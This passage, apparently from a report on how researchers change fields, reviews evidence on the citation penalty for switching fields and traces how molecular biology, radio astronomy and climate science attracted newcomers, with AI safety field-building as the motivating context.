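The measure is less reliable in parts of computer science, where conferences matter more than journals. Publication databases treat each year's conference proceedings as a separate journal, so researchers can appear to pivot when they have only published at the same conference again. Distributed computing and computer hardware were among the few fields where larger pivots were associated with higher impact, although the larger computer science fields showed the usual penalty.

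### The size of the penalty

Hill and colleagues applied the measure to 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015. They called a paper highly cited if it was in the top 5% for its field and year, so the average rate is 5% by construction. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were highly cited, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. Other measures of success showed the same pattern:

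| | Smallest pivots | Largest pivots |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the most-cited 5% | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| Citations relative to the average for the field and year | about 30% above | about 55% below |
| Average citation percentile | 58th | 36th |
| Preprints published within five years | nearly all | about two thirds |

The last row covers 1.07 million preprints from 2015 to 2018. The publication rate was about 35% lower for the largest pivots than for the smallest. If the same had been true of the older papers, a large pivot would have had about a 1.4% chance (2.2% × 0.65) of becoming a highly cited publication. But an unpublished preprint is not always a failure, and many AI safety researchers never send their work to a journal.

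The penalty appeared in 93.5% of the 153 fields with enough papers to test, and it grew steeper over time in 88% of them. An evaluator for The Unjournal (2025), which publishes open reviews of research, questioned the use of journals instead of fields and asked whether the timing of rewards could explain the result. Hill and colleagues checked both points. When they replaced about 40,000 journals with 154 fields, the pivots looked smaller but the penalty remained. The penalty was also similar whether they counted citations over two, five or ten years.

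These comparisons are across different researchers, and less successful ones may pivot more. To control for this, Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same author, using a sample from 2005 to 2010. Across all authors in the sample, papers with a pivot of 1 were 7.5 percentage points less likely to be highly cited than papers with a pivot of 0. The gap was 4.1 points between papers by the same author, so differences between authors accounted for nearly half of the original gap.

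Even the smaller figure could mislead if researchers pivot at bad moments, such as when they run out of ideas. To study unplanned moves, Hill and colleagues used the retractions of 13,455 papers. They compared scientists who had cited a retracted paper but had not written it with similar scientists who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retractions, those who had cited the retracted paper more than once moved 0.037 further from their earlier work on the pivot scale, and their rate of highly cited papers fell by 0.7 points.

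This is good evidence that researchers who have to abandon a line of work lose impact, but it probably exaggerates how much they lose from the move itself. A fall of 0.7 points for a pivot of 0.037 would scale to 19 points for a full pivot, more than four times the gap within one author's work. A retraction may also reduce the value of any work these scientists continue in the old area, a difficulty that researchers who leave a healthy field for a more important problem don't have.

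COVID-19 drew researchers towards a new subject instead of pushing them out of an old one. Hill and colleagues found 95,500 papers on it from 2020. These papers had on average 1.5 more authors than was normal for their fields, and their authors worked with new collaborators unusually often. In most fields, researchers who wrote about COVID-19 were more experienced and had better citation records than colleagues who did not. Even so, papers further from their authors' earlier work tended to appear in less influential journals. This was also true when Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person. The pattern appeared in about 60% of fields for COVID-19 papers, compared with 90% for other papers from that year.

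Hill and colleagues judged papers by their journals' past record because the papers were too new to have collected citations. That record is a poor guide to the attention a paper will get in a pandemic, and neither it nor citations show whether the work was sound. *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature* warned that many authors may have lacked the right background and that hasty research may have low validity.

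### Reputation or expertise

The penalty could arise because readers in the new field don't know the newcomer, who would then need introductions and well-known co-authors. It could also arise because the newcomer lacks expertise and needs time to learn.

Hill and colleagues tested whether reputation explains the penalty by comparing papers that the same author had published in the same journal. A journal's readers presumably know an author about equally well whichever paper they are reading. If the penalty arose only because readers didn't know the author, it should have almost disappeared in this comparison, but it fell by only 26%, from 4.1 points to 3.1. Even that fall may not be due to reputation, because the comparison also removes any loss from publishing in a less prominent journal, and a paper may end up in such a journal because it is weak.

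Lost reputation alone does not easily explain the penalty for changing field, because researchers who have just started have little reputation to lose and are penalized too. Among authors with equal recent output, those in their first three years lost 5.0 points after a full pivot, compared with 3.1 points for those with at least ten years' experience. The margins of error are too wide to show that beginners lose more.

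The evidence for expertise as an explanation is less direct. High-pivot papers tend to cite unusual combinations of journals without the conventional background that highly cited papers normally also have. Researchers who don't yet know a field's standard literature would be expected to write such papers. But when Hill and colleagues compared papers that were almost equally conventional, the penalty was about as large as before, so missing background references cannot explain much of it.

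The penalty remained even when collaborators could have supplied the missing knowledge. Larger teams and teams with new co-authors had higher impact, but within each kind of team, papers with larger pivots did worse. The same was true with and without a grant. Lack of expertise is therefore the more likely explanation for most of the penalty, mainly because reputation explains so little, although none of these studies measured what the researchers knew.

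### Changing subject before the PhD

If changing field is hard because researchers cannot take their expertise with them, the best time to move may be before they have much of it. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) examined 171,347 applications to PhD programmes at a large American public university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to study a different subject from their previous degree. The researchers measured the distance between the two subjects by how much the wording of abstracts published in each differed.

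A study of applicants to one university found that the average pivot was associated with a 5.3% lower chance of admission, after accounting for grades, programme, year and other characteristics. The university accepted 15% of applicants overall, so the difference is 0.8 percentage points, or about eight fewer offers per thousand applicants. A drop of 0.06 in undergraduate grade average, on a four-point scale, had about the same effect.

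Students who were admitted after changing subject also took longer to graduate. The average pivot went with a 10.7% lower graduation hazard, which is the chance that a student who has not yet graduated will do so in the next short interval. Xiang and colleagues found no significant difference in how many papers these students published or how often they were cited. Students who changed subject also weren't reliably more common in the top fifth of their cohort, as they would be if changing subject were a risk that occasionally led to great success.

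A referee in the target field appeared to help. For the average pivot, the admission penalty was about 1.1 points without such a referee and 0.3 points with one. This difference was not statistically significant on the researchers' main measure of distance, but it was on two alternative measures. Even if the pattern is real, the referee's letter may not be the cause, because an applicant who can get one has probably already taken a course or worked in a laboratory in that field.

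The results for enrolled students are less certain than those for admissions. If committees are good at spotting applicants who will struggle after changing subject, those applicants never enrol, and the data understate the harm of changing. The data could also overstate it, because students who like novelty may be more likely both to change subject and to lose interest in a degree. The study also covers only one university. Still, applicants have few scientific contacts or publications to lose, so something other than a lost reputation must be holding them back. Missing coursework and committees' doubts about their commitment are plausible explanations.

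### When staying has a cost

A researcher's old field may also change while they decide whether to leave. In December 2012, researchers presented AlexNet, a neural network that recognised images far more accurately than earlier systems. Over the next decade, deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, displaced much of the statistical work that had dominated machine learning. Bao, Lu and Li (2026) studied what happened to researchers already in the field in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*.

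The study followed 5,359 researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, two leading machine learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012. For each later year, it used software to score, from 0 to 100, how closely a researcher's new titles and abstracts resembled their earlier ones, and called this score persistence. It measured impact by ranking each paper's citations against those of other papers at the same conference that year.

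After 2012, ten extra points of persistence were associated with about 0.28 more papers a year but a citation rank 1.8 percentile points lower. The drop in citation rank was close to zero from 2013 to 2015, so researchers who had carried on as before would have seen little sign by then that this was a mistake. By 2022 the drop had reached about 2.8 percentile points.

Researchers who had recently published a lot adapted more slowly, as did those in larger, older teams. Highly cited researchers were also slower to adapt, but the relationship was weak. Bao and colleagues note that this reluctance may be reasonable, since staying close to earlier work kept researchers' output high. They also suggest that a change of this kind can create openings for lower-status scientists even while established ones are still active. Azoulay and colleagues had found such openings in biomedicine after leading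 scientists died.

Some of the lost impact reflects the declining popularity of older topics. When Bao and colleagues compared papers on the same topic, the penalty shrank by about a fifth. In another check, they matched 926 pairs of researchers who had looked similar before 2013 but differed in how much they later persisted. The more persistent researchers published 0.84 more papers a year, while their impact was only about one percentile point lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The gain in output from staying is therefore better established than the loss of impact.

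Many of the original group stopped publishing at the two conferences, and those who left had tended to be less productive and less cited. Bao and colleagues estimated that including them would make the penalty slightly larger. Deep learning advanced unusually fast, with much help from industry, so persistence may not carry the same penalty in other fields.

These findings are consistent with the pivot penalty. Hill and colleagues averaged over moves in every direction, including many into subjects that made little progress, while Bao and colleagues studied a period when one direction was becoming much more rewarding. Most of the researchers who moved in that direction could also stay within machine learning.

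The measured effect of changing field also depends on how long after the move it is measured. de Rassenfosse, Higham and Penner (2022), in *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent*, studied 29,197 well-published biomedical researchers over successive three-year periods. Those who concentrated on a few topics gained more citations per paper, especially early in their careers. Yet researchers who changed direction more from one period to the next also had higher impact afterwards. The two findings are compatible because a researcher can leave one narrow topic and then concentrate on another. The first papers after a move may do badly and later ones may recover. But the sample includes only researchers with long, successful careers, so it leaves out anyone whose career ended after a bad move.

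### Early and late entrants to neural networks

Neural networks were unpopular with researchers for much of their history. In the 1960s, leading AI researchers argued that the perceptron, an early single-layer network, was fundamentally flawed and that others should not waste much effort on the approach. By the early 1970s, perhaps a few hundred people worldwide still worked on it. The field recovered in the 1980s and had several thousand researchers by the end of the decade.

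Rappa and Debackere surveyed neural network researchers in 1990. They classed the earliest quarter of respondents to enter the field as pioneers and compared 95 pioneers in academic posts with 282 academics who had arrived later. The pioneers gave more weight to the intellectual appeal of neural networks and less to funding, recognition, the success of others and the opinions of leading researchers. They expected to stay in the field for more than ten years, while later entrants expected to stay for two to five.

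Nearly 70% of the pioneers in the neural network survey had started as students, compared with about 54% of the later group. Rappa and Debackere suggest that students can take risks because they have no reputation to protect and because a failed project is a normal part of learning. A professor has more to lose, since even tenure does not protect against colleagues' disapproval. The PhD admissions data suggest that students are also penalized for changing discipline, but the students in the survey may have avoided this penalty by changing topic within their discipline.

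Pioneers who entered the field as students had similar motives to those who entered after finishing their degrees. The later entrants had typically been working for about eight years. This suggests that an unfashionable field can recruit some established researchers as well as students, and that promises of funding or status may not be what attracts the first to join.

The survey has a serious weakness as a guide to the risks, because it reached only people who were still publishing on neural networks in 1988 or 1989. It missed those who joined in the 1960s and gave up, so it would make pioneers look persistent even if many had quit. The respondents were also recalling past decisions, some made many years earlier, and the field's success since then had given them reason to remember their curiosity better than their doubts.

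### What the averages leave out

Citations measure attention from other researchers, which may differ greatly from a project's value to society. In the previous section's worked example, the neglected problem had an expected social gain of 10 and the established one had 0.2. Hill and colleagues estimate that switching to a new field is associated with a drop of about 40% in the chance of writing a highly cited paper. If the chance of solving the neglected problem fell by the same proportion, its expected gain would be 6, still 30 times that of the established problem. But the researcher's expected credit would fall from 0.4 to 0.24, making an already unattractive career move worse.

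The penalty extends beyond academic attention. Patents were less likely to cite high-pivot papers, and inventors who moved far from their previous patents produced inventions that investors valued less. Patent citations and investors' valuations are not good measures of whether research prevents a disaster, but they make it harder to dismiss the penalty as academic snobbery towards outsiders.

Researchers who change field are also self-selected. In *Off the beaten path*, Kelchtermans, Neicu and Veugelers found that senior scientists and those with larger networks of co-authors were more likely to enter new fields. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) found that, among 2,094 high-energy physicists, those with more varied knowledge and contacts changed research areas more. If the people who move are the ones best prepared for it, the average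 losses among movers understate what a typical colleague would lose by moving. But some movers start at a disadvantage. The PhD applicants who changed subject, for example, had slightly lower grades than average.

Others move under pressure. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) found that American scientists changed topics in response to tensions with China, while the Justice Department was investigating suspected foreign influence on research. Someone who avoids a subject because it has become politically risky is in a different position from someone who has found a problem they think is more important, so an average over both is a poor guide to what either should expect. Scientists in general seem wary of large moves, and Xiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which even substantial grants for particular topics did not overcome this wariness.

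The age of the new field may also matter. A biologist who moves into an established branch of chemistry competes with people who have spent decades there. In a field only a few years old, nearly everyone came from another field, so a newcomer has fewer specialists to catch up with. But they also have fewer colleagues to cite their work, so their citation count could be low even if the work is good.

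None of these studies compares the penalty in young and old fields. The closest evidence comes from COVID-19 research, where the penalty was less consistent across fields, although specialists in other coronaviruses already had a head start. Researchers who join a new field early may therefore face less of a disadvantage in expertise than those who join later, when the field has more of its own methods and literature to learn.

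## How physicists and chemists helped found molecular biology

Molecular biology explains living things through the structure and behaviour of their molecules, especially those that carry heredity. It took shape between the 1930s and the 1950s, and many of its early researchers had trained in physics or chemistry. Nobody yet knew how genes copied themselves, so these newcomers had few specialists to catch up with. But they had to learn how to experiment on living things, and they needed funding while they learned.

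### Out of physics and towards the gene

By about 1930 physicists had settled the basic theory of quantum mechanics, and some of them wanted another problem as deep. In a 1932 lecture the Danish physicist Niels Bohr suggested that biology might need its own principles, much as atomic physics had. Max Delbrück, a young German theorist who heard him, began to move into biology. Kohler, in *The Management of Science*, writes that Bohr, Delbrück and other physicists were soon predicting a quantum revolution in biology.

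Physics also lost prestige during the Depression, when critics blamed physical science for the slump and some called for a moratorium on research. According to Kohler, some physical scientists turned to biology and psychology for problems that might restore their standing and keep their research programmes going.

Some scientists also moved for political reasons. Delbrück left Nazi Germany for the United States in 1937 on a fellowship from the Rockefeller Foundation, a large American philanthropy. Salvador Luria, an Italian physician, fled to France and then to New York, arriving in 1940. Both were already interested in genes, so exile affected their location more than their choice of subject.

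Leo Szilard, who helped start the American atomic bomb project and then opposed using the bomb on Japan, took up biology after the war. Harvey (2012), in *Social Research Glossary*, places him with Delbrück among the physicists who had decided by 1934 that the future of their subject lay in biology, so the bomb may not be what drove him out of physics.

The gene attracted physicists partly because Delbrück had described it in their terms. The number of mutations that X-rays cause in fruit flies rises in proportion to the dose, as one would expect if a single hit can alter a gene. In a 1935 paper with the geneticist Nikolai Timoféeff-Ressovsky and the radiation physicist Karl Zimmer, Delbrück proposed that a gene is a stable arrangement of atoms, like a molecule, and that a mutation is a jump to another stable arrangement. Physicists could then ask how such a small structure survives unchanged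 from one generation to the next.

Few people read the paper, which was hard to find. Erwin Schrödinger, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, brought its model to a much larger audience in *What Is Life?* (1944), a short book based on his lectures in Dublin. He described the gene as an "aperiodic solid". An ordinary crystal repeats one pattern, so it can store very little information, but a solid whose pattern keeps varying could hold what he called a "miniature code".

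According to *Deep Reads*, a guide to books on the history of molecular genetics, many of the scientists whom the journalist Horace Judson interviewed traced their interest in biology to Schrödinger. But the crystallographer Max Perutz said that the true parts of Schrödinger's book *What Is Life?* were not original and that most of the original parts were known to be false.

Schrödinger's *What Is Life?* could be wrong and still recruit people, but its effect is hard to judge from Judson's interviews. He spoke to people who had succeeded in the field, many years later, and not to physicists who read the book and stayed in physics. Readers also took different things from it. James Watson, who later worked out the structure of DNA with Francis Crick, was already a biologist, and the book drew him to a particular group of researchers more than to a new discipline. According to the National Academies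 Press' *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*, he was attracted by the "legendary figure" of Delbrück that emerged from Schrödinger's pages.

### A virus that anyone could count

Delbrück found his experimental system in 1938, when he joined the biochemist Emory Ellis at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). Ellis was working with bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. He wanted to know what part viruses played in cancer, and had switched to phages because animals were expensive to keep.

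Phages are too small to see under an ordinary microscope, but they are easy to count. A researcher mixes a diluted sample with bacteria and spreads the mixture on a dish. Overnight, the bacteria grow into a cloudy layer, with a clear spot wherever a phage landed and its descendants killed the cells around it. If the researcher dilutes the sample a millionfold, spreads a tenth of a millilitre and counts 50 spots, the original sample contained 50 × 10 × 1,000,000 = 500 million phages per millilitre.

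Ellis and Delbrück used such counts to time an infection. At first the number of spots stays level, because an infected bacterium makes only one spot no matter how many phages are forming inside it. After about half an hour the cell bursts and the count rises sharply. One phage can become about 200 in that time, whereas a generation of fruit flies takes around ten days. The equipment was cheap, and a physicist with no feeling for animals or plants could interpret the results.

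When phages attack a bacterial culture, a few cells survive and pass on their resistance. In 1943 Luria and Delbrück tested whether the attack makes these cells resistant or whether they had already mutated by chance. They grew many separate cultures and exposed each one to phage. If the attack causes resistance, the cultures should have similar numbers of survivors, such as 8, 11 and 10. If resistance comes from earlier mutations, most cultures should have few survivors and an occasional one should have a hundred or more, because a mutation that happens early leaves many descendants. The counts varied far too much for the attack to have caused the resistance. Luria had thought of the experiment and Delbrück supplied the mathematics.

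Researchers still could not easily build on one another's results, because most used phages and bacteria they had isolated themselves. In 1944 Delbrück negotiated the "phage treaty". According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993), those who accepted it agreed to concentrate on seven phages, named T1 to T7, all of which infect the same strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Researchers could now compare measurements from different laboratories.

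The agreement also narrowed what its members studied. The seven phages normally kill the bacteria they infect, so they were of little use for studying lysogeny, in which a phage lies dormant inside a living cell. Delbrück long doubted that lysogeny was real. André Lwoff began studying it in Paris in about 1949, and it became central to later work on how cells switch genes on and off.

### The summer course

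Delbrück had a good experimental system but few people to use it. The sociologist Nicholas Mullins (1972), in *The development of a scientific specialty*, argued that Delbrück started a summer course because he saw that the usual ways of recruiting students would not bring in enough of them soon enough to keep up the momentum of his and Luria's first discoveries.

The course began in 1945 at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island whose director, Milislav Demerec, had himself switched from fruit flies to bacteria and phages. It ran every summer for 26 years, with Delbrück as the main instructor for the first three. It was open to biologists, biochemists and physicists, from young postdoctoral researchers to Szilard, who took it in 1947. Applicants for the first course had to pass a test in elementary calculus, exponential functions and the "multiplication and division of large numbers",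 which they would need constantly for counting phages.

Students in Delbrück's phage course learned the same techniques on the same organisms, and some became teachers. Mark Adams took the course in its second year and then taught it almost every summer. He also wrote a review of phage methods, first published in 1950, which people could use without taking the course. Delbrück also organised research meetings. Eight people came to the first in 1947, and hundreds came to later ones.

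More than 400 students took the course over the years. Of about 130 who attended the first ten, at least 30 became recognised phage researchers or bacterial geneticists. The National Academy of Sciences memoir concludes only that the course must at least have confirmed their interest. People who gave up part of a summer and passed a mathematics test were probably keen already, and nobody followed a comparison group of people who did not attend.

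There is a stronger case that the course trained people. Hill and colleagues' work on the pivot penalty suggests that newcomers to a field struggle mainly because they lack expertise, and the course let them get practical experience in one summer instead of over several years. A physicist could also find out whether the work suited them before giving up a job. The format outlasted the phage group. *Ten Years of the Synthetic Biology Summer Course at Cold Spring Harbor* reports that the laboratory now offers 30 advanced courses.

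### What Warren Weaver paid for

The Rockefeller Foundation began bringing physical scientists and biologists together more than a decade before the course. Warren Weaver, a mathematical physicist, took charge of its natural sciences division in 1932. He wanted to apply the instruments and standards of physics and chemistry to living things, and in 1938 he coined the term "molecular biology" for this work.

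The foundation could easily have chosen another subject. Weaver's predecessor was a plant physiologist who favoured the basic science behind agriculture and forestry. Kohler attributes the choice of biology largely to Weaver's preferences and his view of where science was going. Weaver's first plan also covered earth science, psychology and other subjects, but the foundation's president cut most of them. The financial crisis then led the trustees to drop earth science and suspend large grants to institutions.

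In the 1920s the Rockefeller philanthropies had mostly given universities money for buildings and endowments, and let them decide how to use it. Weaver instead gave grants for particular projects. These grants averaged about $6,700 a year, usually lasted three years, and often paid for collaborations between physical scientists and biologists. The Rockefeller Archive Center points out that small, targeted grants suited a foundation that needed to save money. They also gave Weaver more control, because he could seek out researchers and discreetly influence what they proposed. By the end of 1934 he had chosen 39 projects, 16 of them in biochemistry and biophysics.

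One of these grants went to the chemist Harold Urey and a group of biologists and biochemists at Columbia University. Urey had discovered deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Biochemists could build it into a fat molecule, feed the fat to an animal and trace where the heavy atoms went, which ordinary chemical analysis could not show. Another grant helped The Svedberg in Sweden develop the ultracentrifuge for biochemical work. This machine spins a solution so fast that the large molecules in it settle, so researchers can estimate their weight. Time reported that the University of Wisconsin received $27,500 for an ultracentrifuge, about as much as an average project grant would have paid in four years. According to the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, foundation money also bought X-ray equipment and paid assistants at the Cambridge laboratory where Watson and Crick worked.

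Weaver left most of the leaders of American biochemistry out of his programme because he thought outsiders were doing the most promising work. Kohler credits the programme with much of a new generation of biochemists in the late 1930s, who knew how to use isotopes and the ultracentrifuge. The programme brought in some new people, but it also changed what established scientists did. Weaver wrote in 1936 that a considerable part of the money had produced more research without changing its nature, although some projects would not have happened without it.

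Simon Flexner, who ran the separate Rockefeller Institute for medical research, objected to the programme in 1934. He feared that scientists would choose subjects for the grants rather than out of interest in the work. Even Raymond Fosdick, the trustee who did most to protect Weaver, admitted that plenty of institutions would become enthusiastic about any subject that a rich foundation said interested it. A funder in that position cannot easily tell whether an applicant has become interested in the subject or has only learned what to write.

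In 1938 Weaver observed that able young physicists hesitated to enter biophysics because it offered little chance of a permanent job. To change this, the foundation would have had to endow chairs, build laboratories and train recruits, which it was unwilling to do. It preferred to fund established disciplines, where a new technique could produce results quickly.

In the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1958* (1958), Weaver reported that his division had appropriated $88.3 million over 27 years, of which $48.9 million went to experimental biology and most of the rest to agriculture. Work joining biology to physics received $3.3 million, roughly a third of what work joining biology to chemistry received. Weaver refused to say what the grants had achieved, calling each one "an experiment without a control" because nobody could know what would have happened without it. He added that the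 foundation had often paid only a small part of the cost.

*A Report on Scientific Branch-Creation*, a forum post about Weaver's programme, overstates his role when it describes him as having "basically created the field". Much of the money for phage research came from outside the programme. Creager (2010) notes in *The paradox of the phage group* that polio and cancer charities were important funders of virus research. The polio foundation supported Delbrück's phage project at Caltech, and it gave Watson a fellowship after he lost an earlier one by moving to Cambridge. These charities aimed to defeat disease, but their money also supported scientists who wanted to understand the gene.

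### From scattered researchers to a specialty

Mullins used the phage group to describe how a specialty grows. He traced four kinds of ties between scientists: seriously discussing current research, publishing together, training students and working in the same laboratory. As these ties multiply, a field can pass through four stages.

| Stage | How the researchers are connected |
|---|---|
| Paradigm group | They approach a problem in a similar way but may not know one another |
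| Network | They talk and collaborate regularly, mostly in twos and threes |
| Cluster | Several established researchers and their students gather at one or a few institutions, and outsiders recognise them as a group |
| Specialty | Institutions regularly train people and hire them into jobs that belong to the field |

For the phage group, the first stage lasted from about 1935 to 1945, when several people were working on phages in different places and the war kept many of them apart. They then got in touch and met through the course. They became a cluster around Cold Spring Harbor and Caltech, where Delbrück accepted a chair of biology in December 1946 and could at last train graduate students. When those students found posts elsewhere, the cluster dispersed and the specialty replaced it.

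More than 40% of the group were physicists. Turnover was high, and even the earliest members mostly moved on. Delbrück himself turned to a light-sensitive fungus in the early 1950s. The group grew without depending on a fixed core of founders, because newcomers arrived faster than others left. Recruitment peaked in the network stage, before the group had a settled institutional base. Rappa and Debackere similarly found that neural network pioneers cared less about funding and recognition than later entrants did.

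Mullins thought that most groups never complete the four stages. The conditions he listed for success included a research programme, someone to organise the group, a place to train students and access to money. In a review of the model, Harvey criticises Mullins for not examining how the money became available. Harvey also argues that a scheme this flexible can fit almost any successful field in hindsight, and thinks Mullins got much of the history of the Chicago school wrong when he applied it to American sociology. The stages usefully describe how contacts among researchers change, but they do not predict which scattered group will become a field.

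### Movers in psychology and radio astronomy

An earlier theory centres on career prospects. In *Social factors in the origins of a new science*, Ben-David and Collins (1966) asked why experimental psychology took off in nineteenth-century Germany when similar ideas were available in France and Britain. German physiology had grown quickly and then run short of professorships, while philosophy had more professorships but lower standing. A physiologist who wanted a professorship could move to philosophy and keep his status as a scientist by applying his laboratory methods to the mind.

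Wilhelm Wundt followed this route. He had trained in medicine and physiology, took a chair of philosophy at Leipzig in 1875 and opened a psychology laboratory there a few years later. Ben-David and Collins called the process role hybridisation, in which people who change fields combine the methods of one job with the subject of another to create a new kind of job. They can then train successors, which isolated thinkers with the same ideas cannot do. The historian Dorothy Ross challenged their historical account the following year.

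The theory only partly explains the origins of the phage group. Delbrück did much of his early phage work while employed to teach physics at Vanderbilt University, so he was not escaping a profession that had no room for him. After he had made his name in biology, four institutions tried to recruit him and Vanderbilt promised him whatever he wanted. The theory better explains why Weaver's young physicists stayed out of biophysics. They were strongly attracted to the field but saw no prospect of a job in it.

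Radio astronomy grew through a different kind of move, from wartime radar into astronomy. Karl Jansky detected radio waves from our galaxy in the early 1930s while studying sources of radio noise for Bell Telephone Laboratories. Grote Reber then mapped them with a home-made telescope, but astronomers took little interest, according to Longair's *Tuning in to the cosmos*. Wartime radar work produced much better receivers and aerials, and people who knew how to use them. According to a University of Cambridge history, all the pioneers who exploited this technology came from radar.

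One of them was Martin Ryle. Smith, who helped with an early experiment in 1946, recalls that the physicist Jack Ratcliffe brought Ryle to Cambridge to help rebuild Ratcliffe's research on the upper atmosphere. Ratcliffe encouraged Ryle to study the radio waves from the sun that others had recently detected. The leading Australian group also consisted of radio physicists and engineers with no background in astronomy.

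*Astronomy Transformed: The Emergence of Radio Astronomy in Britain* (Edge and Mulkay, 1976) traces the field's growth. Mulkay argued more generally that new fields often branch off when researchers with a transferable technique notice problems that nobody is working on. These researchers need not overthrow an established theory or be escaping a bad job market. The radar scientists who took up radio astronomy could start in the physics laboratories that already employed them, and they had little competition from astronomers.

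Weaver's programme resembles radio astronomy more than the phage group does. Its isotopes and ultracentrifuges came from physics and chemistry, just as radio astronomy's receivers came from radar. In the phage group, Delbrück brought mainly mathematics and a preference for simple systems, and he had to learn his experimental technique from a biochemist. Molecular biology was also a less open field than radio astronomy, because geneticists and biochemists were already studying genes and proteins.

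### The historians' dispute

Historians agree that physicists and chemists entered biology, but they disagree about how much difference this made and why. Kohler emphasises management. He argues that Weaver's steady selection of projects changed biochemistry, partly because Weaver ignored the boundaries between disciplines.

Lily Kay gave the foundation a larger role in *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), arguing that it and Caltech developed the new biology together, with the ambition of understanding and managing human behaviour. Weaver's own words lend her some support. In 1934 he asked the trustees whether genetics could one day breed "superior men" and whether science could make human conduct rational. Kohler documents the same appeals but shows that they also helped Weaver when the trustees were demanding social relevance. Weaver was rather relieved when the foundation moved research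 on sex and hormones to another division in 1937. This suggests that the social ambition helped him win approval more than it determined which experiments he later backed, although it may well have influenced the original choice of biology.

Pnina Abir-Am questioned in 1982 whether the programme had been innovative. She argued that it used the prestige of physics to extend physicists' authority over biology, and that it mostly transferred existing instruments while passing over more original proposals. Flexner had complained at the time that there was "something anomalous" about mathematicians and physicists dominating biological research. Evelyn Fox Keller, a historian trained as a physicist, likewise argued in 1990 that physicists contributed authority and a way of talking about life as well as skills. That authority was still evident in 1968, when British experts quoted in Olby's *The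 Molecular Revolution in Biology* (1990) traced molecular biology largely to the concepts of physics, chemistry and mathematics, and did not mention biology.

Biochemists had reason to object to this version of events. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues, all medical researchers, reported that DNA could transfer an inherited trait from one strain of bacteria to another. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff then found that two of DNA's components occur in equal amounts, as do the other two, an important clue to its structure. Neither discovery depended on a physicist who had moved into biology. Without the phage group, biochemists would probably still have worked on DNA, though perhaps with less interest in it as a carrier of information.

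Members of the phage group did much to make it famous. In 1966 they published a volume of recollections for Delbrück's sixtieth birthday, *Phage and the Origins of Molecular Biology*. John Kendrew, who had worked out the first protein structure, reviewed it and protested that it neglected the field's other main origin, the work of researchers who used X-rays to study large molecules. Harvey adds that people identified and named the group only in retrospect, so anyone counting its members has to decide who belonged.

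The strongest claims for the phage group's influence depend on tracing who taught whom. Blue Skies Bench Space, a history of a London cancer research institute, traces virtually every line of American molecular biologists back to Delbrück, Luria or their collaborator Alfred Hershey. But scientists usually have several teachers, each of whom had several more, so after a few generations most people in a field will have some link to any energetic early teacher. These lineages do not show that the phage group founded the field, because the same people might be traced just as easily to a biochemist or a crystallographer.

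More modest claims about recruitment are easier to support, because they do not depend on who deserves credit for DNA. Physicists joined phage research in large numbers, and the phage course trained many newcomers. Weaver's grants drew physical scientists into particular biological projects, even if he exaggerated the novelty of the whole programme. Schrödinger's influence is less certain because the evidence consists of memories, though they come from many people, including some outside the phage group. It is much harder to show that any of these influences was indispensable. Delbrück had turned to biology before there was a book, a course or a Rockefeller programme to attract him, and some of the physicists who followed might have done the same.

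## How research fields formed around dangers: climate change, chemical mutagens and medical errors

Research on climate change, gene-damaging chemicals and medical errors grew because scientists thought these things were dangerous and too few people were studying them. That makes these fields closer precedents for AI safety than molecular biology, where the physicists who joined Delbrück mostly wanted to solve a puzzle about heredity.

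In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (2005), the sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross compared the people who promote a new field to a social movement. They define a scientific or intellectual movement as a group that organises to change what scholars study or how they study it, has a fairly coherent programme for doing so, and faces objections from many colleagues. The dispute is partly political, because a successful movement changes who gets attention, jobs and money. *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014) quotes four conditions that Frickel and Gross think make such movements more likely to emerge or succeed.

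Movements are more likely to emerge when high-status scientists have complaints about the main direction of their discipline. They risk less than newcomers do by criticising it, and colleagues are more likely to listen to them. Many of those who join may still be junior researchers, just as many students joined the neural networks movement.

Success then depends partly on resources, including grants, jobs, prestige and access to rare equipment or data. Members also need places to spend time with possible recruits, as Delbrück did at his summer course. Finally, they have to frame their ideas to fit what people in existing fields care about. A geneticist may ignore a general appeal to fight pollution but respond to the suggestion that a common food additive causes mutations, because geneticists study mutations.

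Frickel told Muehlhauser that he thinks it is largely a mistake to believe that the best new ideas drive science. He thinks a movement needs good ideas, but the ideas that succeed have champions who build networks and alliances. This is plausible but hard to test. Success attracts money and prestige, so finding both in a thriving field does not show that they caused it to thrive. It is also easy to conclude, after a framing has succeeded, that it suited its audience. The order of events is therefore important evidence, and it differed between the three fields.

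### Military money and the greenhouse effect

In 1950 climate change was hardly a research subject. The historian Spencer Weart, in the American Institute of Physics' *Climate Science as a Profession* (2025), describes the climatology of the time as a backwater whose members mostly compiled weather statistics for farmers and engineers. For engineers designing dams, for example, they estimated the size of a once-in-a-century flood from past records, assuming that the climate would stay the same. Researchers in a dozen or so other disciplines studied climate change, but usually for only a year or so before returning to other topics, and many did not know of one another.

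The Second World War brought new people into meteorology. Carl-Gustaf Rossby's department at the University of Chicago trained about 1,700 people in one-year courses, mainly to forecast weather for the armed forces. Some wartime recruits stayed in the field, including Edward Lorenz, later famous for his work on chaos, who had intended to be a mathematician until the army made him a forecaster. Rossby's group later treated the whole atmosphere as one physical system, and its students took this approach to other universities.

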